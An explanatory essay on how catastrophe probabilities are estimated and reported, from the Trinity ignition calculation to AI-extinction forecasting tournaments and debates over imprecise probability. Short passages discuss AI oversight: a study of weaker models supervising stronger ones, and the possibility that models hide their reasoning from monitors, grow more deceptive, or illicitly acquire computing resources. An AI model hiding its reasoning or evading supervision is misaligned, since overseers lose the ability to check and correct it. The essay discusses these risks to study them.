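The best-known risk estimate for a human-made catastrophe is probably the one associated with the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the heat might start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. According to the usual story, Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, calculated that the chance was slightly less than three in a million and let the work continue.

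The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in March 1959, based on an interview with Compton. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton described the worry without giving a probability, and wrote that the physicists needed a firm conclusion that a bomb could not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later insisted that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probability.

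The surviving technical report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, doesn't contain the figure either. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote it in 1946, a year after the test, drawing on wartime work. They compared the energy that colliding nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation. A reaction can spread only if it releases more energy than it loses. They assumed that the nuclei reacted about as readily as they could, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The smallest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6, at a temperature far higher than the bombs of the time could produce throughout a large enough volume of air.

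To turn a safety factor of 1.6 into a probability, we have to assume how wrong the calculation might be. If errors in the ratio follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and are typically about 11%, the chance that the true ratio is below 1 is three in a million. If they are typically 30%, it is about 4%. The ten-thousandfold gap between these figures comes entirely from the assumed size of the error. Both figures overstate the danger, since Konopinski and colleagues had already chosen pessimistic inputs. They didn't estimate the size of the error themselves. They judged a runaway reaction unlikely, and recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

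### A "Compton constant" for AI

In May 2025 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate what he called the Compton constant, the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. He told *The Guardian* that companies have to work out the percentage, and that feeling good about their systems isn't enough. His own estimate was above 90%. Tegmark hoped that if several companies published similar figures, governments would find the political will to agree on safety rules.

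Tegmark's estimate accompanied *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni. They had language models play games in which a weaker model tries to supervise a stronger one, and fitted curves to show how the weaker model's success depends on the gap in general ability. At a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, also used to rate chess players, the supervisor succeeded in 51.7% of debates but only 9.4% of simulated wargames. These measurements may help developers choose between methods of supervision. Deriving a 90% chance of losing control from them requires further assumptions about how closely the games resemble real supervision, how large the gap will be and what else people will do to stay in control.

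The case for asking companies to calculate the risk is still strong. NASA's managers could keep believing in 1 in 100,000 because nobody made them show how they had reached it. A company required to produce a figure would have to describe how its AI could escape control and estimate how well each safeguard would work. Outsiders could then look for paths the company had missed, as Lewis and colleagues did with reactors.

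Agreement between AI companies on a risk figure would be less informative than Tegmark hopes. Standard & Poor's and Moody's both gave AAA ratings to mortgage securities that failed, because the two agencies had made similar assumptions about house prices. AI companies could likewise all come up with a low figure because they all assume that a model's written reasoning reveals its plans.

Publishing only the percentage would also leave out the event trees, which proved the most useful part of the reactor study. If someone discovered that models can hide their reasoning, readers who had only the total could only distrust it. With the trees, they could find every branch that depends on reading the model's reasoning, raise the failure probability on all of them together, and see which safeguards still work.

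## Expert forecasts and how finely people can judge probability

When nobody has failure data for a branch of an event tree, someone has to judge its probability, and many organizations prefer to leave such judgments vague. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a force of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. In their written report to President Kennedy, they said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable and authorized the Bay of Pigs invasion.

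Friedman and colleagues, who recount this episode, tested the usual defence of vague wording, that world politics is too complex for anyone to judge probabilities finely. They rounded 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence agency between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Each year the project gave the most accurate 2% of them the title "superforecasters".

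### What rounding costs

The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event's true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

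p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

No forecaster can avoid the first term, because the event is uncertain. The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability.

To imitate vague language, Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal categories and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. With seven categories, every forecast from 0 to 14% becomes about 7%. Using three categories is roughly like saying "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence, and using two is roughly like using phrases such as "we judge that". The table shows how much this rounding worsened the Brier score on the average question, with the figure for the median question in brackets.

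| Forecasters | Average score before rounding | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Rounding to seven categories barely reduced the accuracy of untrained people's forecasts, so the extra detail in them carried little information. It increased superforecasters' error a lot, but the 40.4% increase is relative to an error that was often tiny before rounding. Suppose an event has a 1% chance. A forecast of 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and rounding it to 7.1% adds about 0.0038, which makes the score 38% worse. If the chance is 47%, rounding a forecast of 47% to 50% adds 0.0009 to a score of 0.249, which is less than 0.4%.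 The real forecasts followed the same pattern. Rounding increased superforecasters' error by 85.8% on average in the lowest and highest of the seven categories, but by only 1.8% in the middle one.

Skilled forecasters can make valuable fine distinctions near zero, but most people don't make them well. Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme estimates slightly improved the score on the median question. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the improvement was 7.5%. Practice and an hour of training in probability helped people make finer distinctions. Education, numeracy and performance on reasoning tests made no detectable difference among people who were otherwise equally accurate.

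On average, the volunteers made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for the longer and shorter horizons in their data, but they had no forecasts that looked many years ahead. Their study is good evidence that the Joint Chiefs should have written "30%", but it can't show whether anyone can distinguish a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 from a 3% chance.

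### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find. In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, began a tournament meant to cope with these difficulties. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They made private forecasts, then spent four months discussing them in teams, with cash prizes for explanations that their teammates found useful.

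By the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Forecasts varied more within each group than between the two medians. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48, while the middle half of the superforecasters ranged from roughly zero to 1%. The 0.38% figure precisely describes the middle of one group's forecasts in 2022, but its second digit is not evidence about the size of the risk.

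Discussion did little to close the gap. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that the medians before discussion were 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The difference fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger also suspects that AI news during those months may have caused some of the change.

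Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. This is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of an embarrassing result, rather than weighing evidence as ideal statisticians would. In support of this explanation, Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

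The format may have been partly to blame. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* complained about slow comment threads, hasty notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

A smaller follow-up makes it harder to attribute the disagreement to the format alone. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would narrow their disagreement. According to Karger, they expected the best of these questions to close only about one percentage point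 of the gap.

Yet the two groups agreed on a good deal. The sceptics put the chance that AI would outperform people in almost all economically important work by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. The sceptics put the chance of a broader set of AI disasters over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement over this century may therefore be about how soon a disaster would come rather than whether AI is dangerous.

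Nobody can check the forecasts against outcomes until 2100, so the tournament also asked people to predict each other's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who were best at this put the risk of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. People who understand their opponents' arguments may end up less worried. The pattern may also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. If most participants gave low estimates, anyone with a low estimate would predict the others well, even if those estimates were wrong.

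### From 2% to one in 30 million

The Institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. Researchers then gave the same people examples of rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to one in 15 million.

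The researchers changed the format and added the examples together, so we can't tell which lowered the estimates. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested separating the effects by showing one group rare events written as percentages and another group common events written as odds. The examples clearly had some influence, because when the researchers removed the rarest ones, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger points out that these people may have meant that the risk was very low, without having a particular number in mind.

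One in 30 million may not be the better answer, because a list of rare events could pull estimates down too far, just as a percentage scale could pull them up. But the experiment does show that the public's 2% was not a stable belief. A change of wording can move an estimate by nearly six orders of magnitude, so the choice between 2% and 3% is meaningless.

The Institute had not tried the new format on experts or superforecasters when Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris. An employee, commenting on the tournament in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in those groups, because most of the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a thousandth of the public's shift would be a factor of 600, far more than the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

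### Checking the forecasts of AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
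|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the probability of all four happening would be one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'. But the outcomes weren't independent. Anyone who expected AI in general to improve slowly would have been wrong about all four, so the results are better evidence of one large shared mistake than of four separate ones.

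Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

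Participants' short-term accuracy didn't show whose view of extinction to trust, because the correlations between their accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The results for individuals therefore don't support the conclusion that superforecasters underestimate the danger, even though superforecasters as a group were more surprised by AI progress and less worried about extinction. Karger had expected the first results to be inconclusive, because people who disagreed about extinction often made similar short-term forecasts. More questions will resolve in 2030 and may distinguish better between them.

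### A vote share reported as a probability

Even a well-run survey can measure something other than what people want to know. In 2025 the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts for forecasts. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

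*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the experts were asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for reality, not for that probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and another sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, although the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid" and the second sees a 23% chance.

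The Institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". "Rapid progress" has no objective test, so the researchers asked experts to predict the panel's verdict, which gave them an outcome they could use to score and reward forecasts. But a forecaster can earn a good score on such a question by understanding the panel's opinions rather than AI. More careful averaging couldn't have fixed the original claim, because the forecasts didn't measure what the report said they measured.

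In a later wave of the panel, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters estimated how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. For many questions, they also had to assume a particular pace of AI progress, which helps separate disagreement about pace from disagreement about danger.

### The case against using these estimates in policy

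The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on any of these estimates of extinction risk. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a probability of AI-caused extinction can't provide one. They don't object to the forecasts as research.

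An insurer can justify a probability by pointing to past accidents involving similar drivers. Forecasters have compared AI-caused extinction with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, but we can learn little from either about losing control of a superintelligent machine. A good theory could make up for the lack of similar cases. Physicists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and calculating how much dust a large one would throw up. Nobody has a comparable model of AI development and of how governments will respond to it.

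That leaves the forecaster's track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill in predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, and that ordinary scores barely penalize exaggerating small risks. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who gives a one-in-a-million risk a probability of 1% overstates it by a factor of 10,000, but the expected penalty is only about 0.0001.

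They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score, or about a hundred million with logarithmic scoring. They conclude that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

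That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation assumes that the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel, as it does when two AI models take the same test, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. A test of only rare events would need far fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the rule of three suggests that the estimates are too high. Karger hopes to use known risks, such as deaths from lightning, to learn which ways of asking produce the most accurate answers. But accuracy about lightning might not carry over to AI either, so the objection about dissimilar events still applies.

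Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to join forecasting communities. The tournament's sample gives this some support. According to a comment on the Institute's announcement, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement work on existential risk. Forecasters can also err in the other direction. The benchmark results show that they underestimated AI's abilities, although that isn't the same as underestimating its danger.

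Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible reasons for underestimating the risk because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay replied that uncertainty applies in both directions. The reader asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it, and whether policies shouldn't also work well if the risk is high. This is a good objection, because placing the burden of proof on one side determines who has to make the argument but isn't evidence that the risk is small.

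Karger defends forecasting by arguing that officials already rely on estimates, whether or not they state them. A legislator who holds or refuses a hearing on extinction from AI has presumably judged whether the risk is large enough to deserve one. Writing the estimates down lets other people see where they differ. The Joint Chiefs' 30% was a rough guess, but Kennedy would have learned more from it than he did from "a fair chance".

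Numbers can also be misunderstood. An interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, and she offered about 15% as an optimist's answer. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a vague feeling turned into a number, which others then turn back into a vague feeling. Publishing a range and the reasons for it would help. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the persuasion tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning, and say policymakers should ignore surveys that give only totals.

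Experts' estimates for separate risks don't give a total probability unless we also know how the risks are related. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) describes a three-round study in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The chance of at least one such outcome would be 85% or more if the 18 risks were independent, but could be close to 10% if they largely overlapped. The estimates may still be useful for deciding which risks to study first.

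A rough estimate can still be enough for some decisions. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of extinction from AI, and a government would pay for it if it reduced that risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is then worth taking if the risk is above 0.2%, so the tournament's two medians, 0.38% and 3%, lead to the same decision. If the precaution cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 2% and the medians would lead to opposite decisions. If the risk were one in 30 million, the precaution wouldn't be worthwhile at either price. Karger suspects that people whose estimates differ tenfold would often support the same policies, such as rules on who pays for harm caused by AI.

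Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to use forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effects on employment, because people can check the outcomes. But the milestones have to matter for policy. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, with a match defined by performance on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had little bearing on policy. Forecasts of milestones can also be badly wrong, as the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Mathematical Olympiad was, but people could see that mistake within three years.

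## Whether an unprecedented catastrophe has a precise probability

Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether an unprecedented event, such as human extinction caused by AI, has a precise probability. Some hold that there is too little evidence about such an event to support an exact number, while others hold that anyone who has to act needs one anyway.

### Knight, Keynes and the Bayesian reply

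The economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three kinds of probability. We can calculate the odds for a die from its symmetry, and an insurer can work out the chance of a fire by counting how many houses of a certain type burn down. But a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory may have too few similar cases to count and can only make what Knight called an estimate. Knight used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. An insurer can turn a risk into a regular cost by pooling many houses, but a unique event has no similar cases to pool it with.

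In Knight's account, a manufacturer facing unmeasurable uncertainty still makes an estimate and judges how reliable it is. For a single case considered alone, Knight saw "no difference for conduct" between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty.

John Maynard Keynes doubted that we can even rank all probabilities, in a 1921 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*. Suppose the barometer is high, which suggests a dry day, but the clouds are black. Keynes thought rain might then be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and that we may as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), he wrote of a European war, or the price of copper in twenty years, "We simply do not know." He added that we have to act anyway, so we behave as if we had calculated the odds.

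Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that people's choices reveal those degrees. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2040, and that the catastrophe would leave someone able to pay. If you would buy the ticket for anything less than $5 and sell it for anything more, your degree of belief is 5%. People whose prices break the laws of probability lose money. For example, someone who would pay $5 for this ticket and $98 for one that pays $100 if there is no catastrophe would spend $103 to receive a certain $100. The economist Milton Friedman, quoted by Mises Wire, rejected Knight's distinction and wrote that we can treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event.

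A real choice usually reveals only an upper or lower limit on the chooser's probability. A government that refuses to spend $1 billion to prevent a $100 trillion catastrophe acts as if the probability were below one in 100,000, but its refusal doesn't show how far below. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), also objects that someone forced to name a probability may say 0.8 without having a reason to choose that number.

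### A bet with a range

An imprecise probability represents a degree of belief with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each member has an exact probability and updates it by the usual rules. The committee clearly prefers one option only when all its members do.

Suppose your probability range for the catastrophe is 1% to 20%. A ticket that pays $100 if it happens is worth $1 at the low end and $20 at the high end, so you should buy it below $1 and sell it above $20. At $10, you may decline to do either, because the expected result of buying ranges from a $9 loss to a $10 gain, and that of selling from a $10 loss to a $9 gain.

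This differs from indifference. Someone whose probability is exactly 10% is indifferent at $10 and would buy if the price fell to $9. With the range, you might still decline at $9, because some probabilities in it still imply an expected loss.

A range can also explain choices that no single probability fits. An urn holds 90 marbles, 30 of them red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the reverse. Someone who gives blue a range of probabilities from zero to two thirds can make both choices by favouring known odds. This is only weak support for ranges, because people may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

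A range of probabilities can be too wide for evidence to change. Suppose new evidence is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. That evidence raises a probability of 1% to about 9% and a probability of 20% to about 71%, but a range from 0 to 100% stays the same, however strong the evidence. So if "we simply do not know" means that every probability is open, no evidence can help. Some philosophers conclude that nobody should start from that range.

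### Elga's objection

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. The argument uses two bets offered one after the other, adapted here to the $100 ticket. Someone offers to sell you the ticket for $9 and then, whatever you decide, offers to buy an identical one from you for $11. You know about both offers in advance and learn nothing about the catastrophe between them. If you accept both, you gain $2 whether or not the catastrophe happens.

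Suppose you can buy a bet for $9 that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, and can also sell the same bet for $11. Anyone with an exact probability accepts at least one of these offers, because everyone above 9% wants to buy and everyone below 11% wants to sell. If your probability is a range from 1% to 20%, each offer is optional, so you may refuse both and give up the certain $2 you would gain by accepting both.

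Elga considers several rules that would prevent this. You could bet as if your probability were the midpoint of your range, 10.5%. The ticket would then be worth exactly $10.50 to you, but evidence too thin for an exact probability shouldn't support an exact price either. You could narrow your range after each choice, so that refusing to buy at $9 commits you to a probability of 9% or less. Elga compares this to becoming confident of rain because you put on a poncho. You could also plan to accept the second offer if you refuse the first. But selling for $11 has the same consequences whether or not you refused to buy earlier, so if you care only about money, you have no reason to treat the two situations differently.

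In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend choosing the option whose worst expected result is best, a rule Elga had dismissed. Under this rule, if you buy the ticket, you will then sell, because selling guarantees $2 while keeping it has a worst expected result of −$8. If you refuse to buy, you will also refuse to sell, because selling alone has a worst expected result of −$9. Looking ahead, you see that buying leads to $2 and refusing leads to nothing, so you buy. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) accepts that this rule escapes the argument, but notes that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

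In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. They add that a similar argument would show that any two goods can be compared, which is hard to believe of two very different careers, for example. In any case, an organization that reviews related decisions together can avoid the loss by treating the two offers as one package, because accepting both guarantees $2, which is better than nothing whatever the probability in the range.

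### "Non-canonical" probabilities

Elga's conclusion would require each person to have an exact probability, but different people could have different ones. An argument published online in 2026 is about whether people can be expected to agree. In that argument, a probability is canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same value from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid strike is canonical because astronomers agree about how orbits work, so new observations bring their estimates together. According to the argument, the chance of an unprecedented AI catastrophe isn't canonical, because people disagree about the mechanism itself and the evidence so far fits their rival theories about equally well.

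The reasoning starts from Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other. If both theories predict today's AI equally well, the ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't change the odds. One formal way to set the starting odds is to favour simple theories, halving a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. But a theory's length depends on the language it is written in, so the starting odds can too.

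Suppose catastrophe has a 90% chance under a dangerous theory and a 1% chance under a safe one, and each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior probability. The dangerous theory might be five bits shorter than the safe one in a language built around AI systems with misaligned goals, but five bits longer in a language built around institutions and incentives. Its prior odds are then 32 to 1 in the first language and 1 to 32 in the second, so the overall probability of catastrophe is 87% in the first and 4% in the second.

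Another part of the argument is that the event may not be defined well enough. Some define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No simulation of the future could confirm that a loss was permanent, because people might recover the year after the simulation ended. Anyone counting the simulated futures that end in permanent loss has to choose a cut-off, and each cut-off defines a different event. This is a good reason to distrust exact probabilities of "permanent loss", but a weak reason to distrust exact probabilities of "human extinction by 2100".

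A commenter objected with the example of a planet that no meteor has ever hit. If its inhabitants saw a Moon-sized one approaching, they could work out from physics that they were in danger. The argument's author agreed, but replied that the inhabitants would know the mechanism, whereas people dispute the mechanism by which AI would cause a catastrophe.

The commenter's other objection is harder to answer. People's theories about AI depend on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and everyday evidence bears on all of these, so a careful enough reasoner could test the theories piece by piece. The author replied that reasoning can't help if two complete theories predict everything observed so far equally well. But whether they do is a factual question, and the answer is only assumed in the mathematics. If one theory predicts that models become more deceptive as they become more capable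 and another predicts that they become less so, developers can test them now. Ten independent observations, each twice as likely on the dangerous theory, would raise the lower estimate from 4% to 87%.

People may still disagree after seeing the same evidence if they interpret it in opposite ways. A model that finds thousands of software flaws might alarm someone who expects attackers to use it and reassure someone who expects defenders to. The author therefore suggests that rival camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as an AI illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on whether each sign should raise or lower their estimates.

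### Reporting ignorance separately from chance

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wants experts to report how much they don't know alongside any probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between them, 3/6, represents your ignorance about the three unseen sides. If you assume that those sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3. If you assume that each is equally likely to be starred or blank, it is 5/12, or about 42%. If you state only the probability, readers can't tell which assumption you made.

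Lohn writes such a judgment as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Leaving ignorance out, the probability is

probability = certainty for / (certainty for + certainty against)

The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 25%. An expert with the first has strong evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely but possible, while an expert with the second knows almost nothing. Two groups could share a Belief in catastrophe of 0.0005 but give probabilities of 0.1% and 25% because they disagree about the evidence against it. Lohn notes that we would have to ask real forecasters further questions to find out whether they disagree in this way.

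Combining experts' judgments is less straightforward. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The result depends on whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or evidence against catastrophe, and on how the analyst handles conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

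| What the remainder represents | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but most AI experts have read many of the same papers. Lohn therefore suggests combining their views with logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can produce paradoxical results and that policymakers should be as sceptical of these numbers as of probabilities. Asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe is more useful than the combined figures, because it can reveal a disagreement that two probabilities would not show.

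### An exact number and its resilience

Gregory Lewis proposes a different remedy in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*. He argues that forecasters should give their exact best guess and say how far they would expect it to move if they learned more. For example, someone might put the chance of the United Nations declaring a famine in South Sudan this year at 12%, and add that five more hours of research would probably move the estimate six percentage points up or down. They can't say which, because if they expected the estimate to rise, they should raise it now. Rounding 12% to 10% would discard information without showing how uncertain the estimate was.

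Two equal probabilities can differ greatly in resilience, meaning how little new evidence changes them. Suppose two analysts each estimate a 10% chance that a safeguard will fail the one time a company needs it. The first has evidence equivalent to 100 failures in 1,000 trials, and the second has evidence equivalent to one failure in ten. If the company runs ten more trials without a failure, the first analyst's estimate falls to 100/1,010, or 9.9%, and the second's falls to 1/20, or 5%.

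Now suppose that a failure would cost $1 million and that a perfect replacement costs $80,000. If the company has to decide today, it should buy the replacement on either estimate, since keeping the old safeguard has an expected loss of $100,000. If it can run ten trials first, their value depends on the estimate. They are worth nothing on the well-supported estimate, because no result would change the decision. On the weakly supported one, there is a 47% chance that all ten succeed, which would cut the expected loss to $50,000. The company would then keep the old safeguard and save $30,000 compared with buying the replacement, so the trials are worth about $14,000.

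People can also check claims about resilience sooner than they can check the forecast. If a forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 5% chance and expects a year's study to change that by no more than a factor of two, we can see a year later whether it changed more than that. But an estimate may be resilient because it rests on a lot of evidence, or because no relevant evidence is available. If the 2026 argument is right about AI, a forecast of extinction could stay at 5% for years because there is no relevant evidence, so forecasters should also say what they would expect to learn.

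Exact numbers are also easier to score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no single-number score can reward honest ranges the way the Brier score rewards honest probabilities.

### When the choice changes a decision

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a precaution would certainly prevent it. The table compares someone who puts the probability of the catastrophe at 5% with two people who put it between 1% and 20%. One of these two treats buying the precaution as optional when some probabilities in the range favor it and others don't. The other chooses the option whose worst expected result across the range is least bad.

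| Cost of the precaution | Worth buying if the risk is above | Exactly 5% | 1% to 20%, optional when divided | 1% to 20%, by worst expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 0.5% | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| $3 billion | 3% | Buy | Either | Buy |
| $10 billion | 10% | Don't buy | Either | Buy |
| $30 billion | 30% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

For the cheapest and most expensive precautions, the three make the same choices and differ only in how they report their beliefs. Their choices can differ only when the threshold falls inside the range. In this example, going by the worst expected result means acting as though the risk were 20%. Stating how resilient the 5% is would not change any of the choices unless the buyer could wait for more evidence.

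The difference matters most when a policy could do either good or harm. Restricting AI might prevent a catastrophe, or it might make one more likely by leaving less careful developers in the lead. If the range of its expected effects includes both benefit and harm, the optional rule gives no reason to prefer restriction to doing nothing. Some people argue that this is true of every attempt to benefit the world as a whole. Grilo (2026), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a post that shares its title with Elga's paper, rejects that argument because it relies on imprecise probabilities. Exact probabilities almost always favour one option, but when the evidence is this thin, the choice may depend on a slight leaning that other reasonable people don't share.

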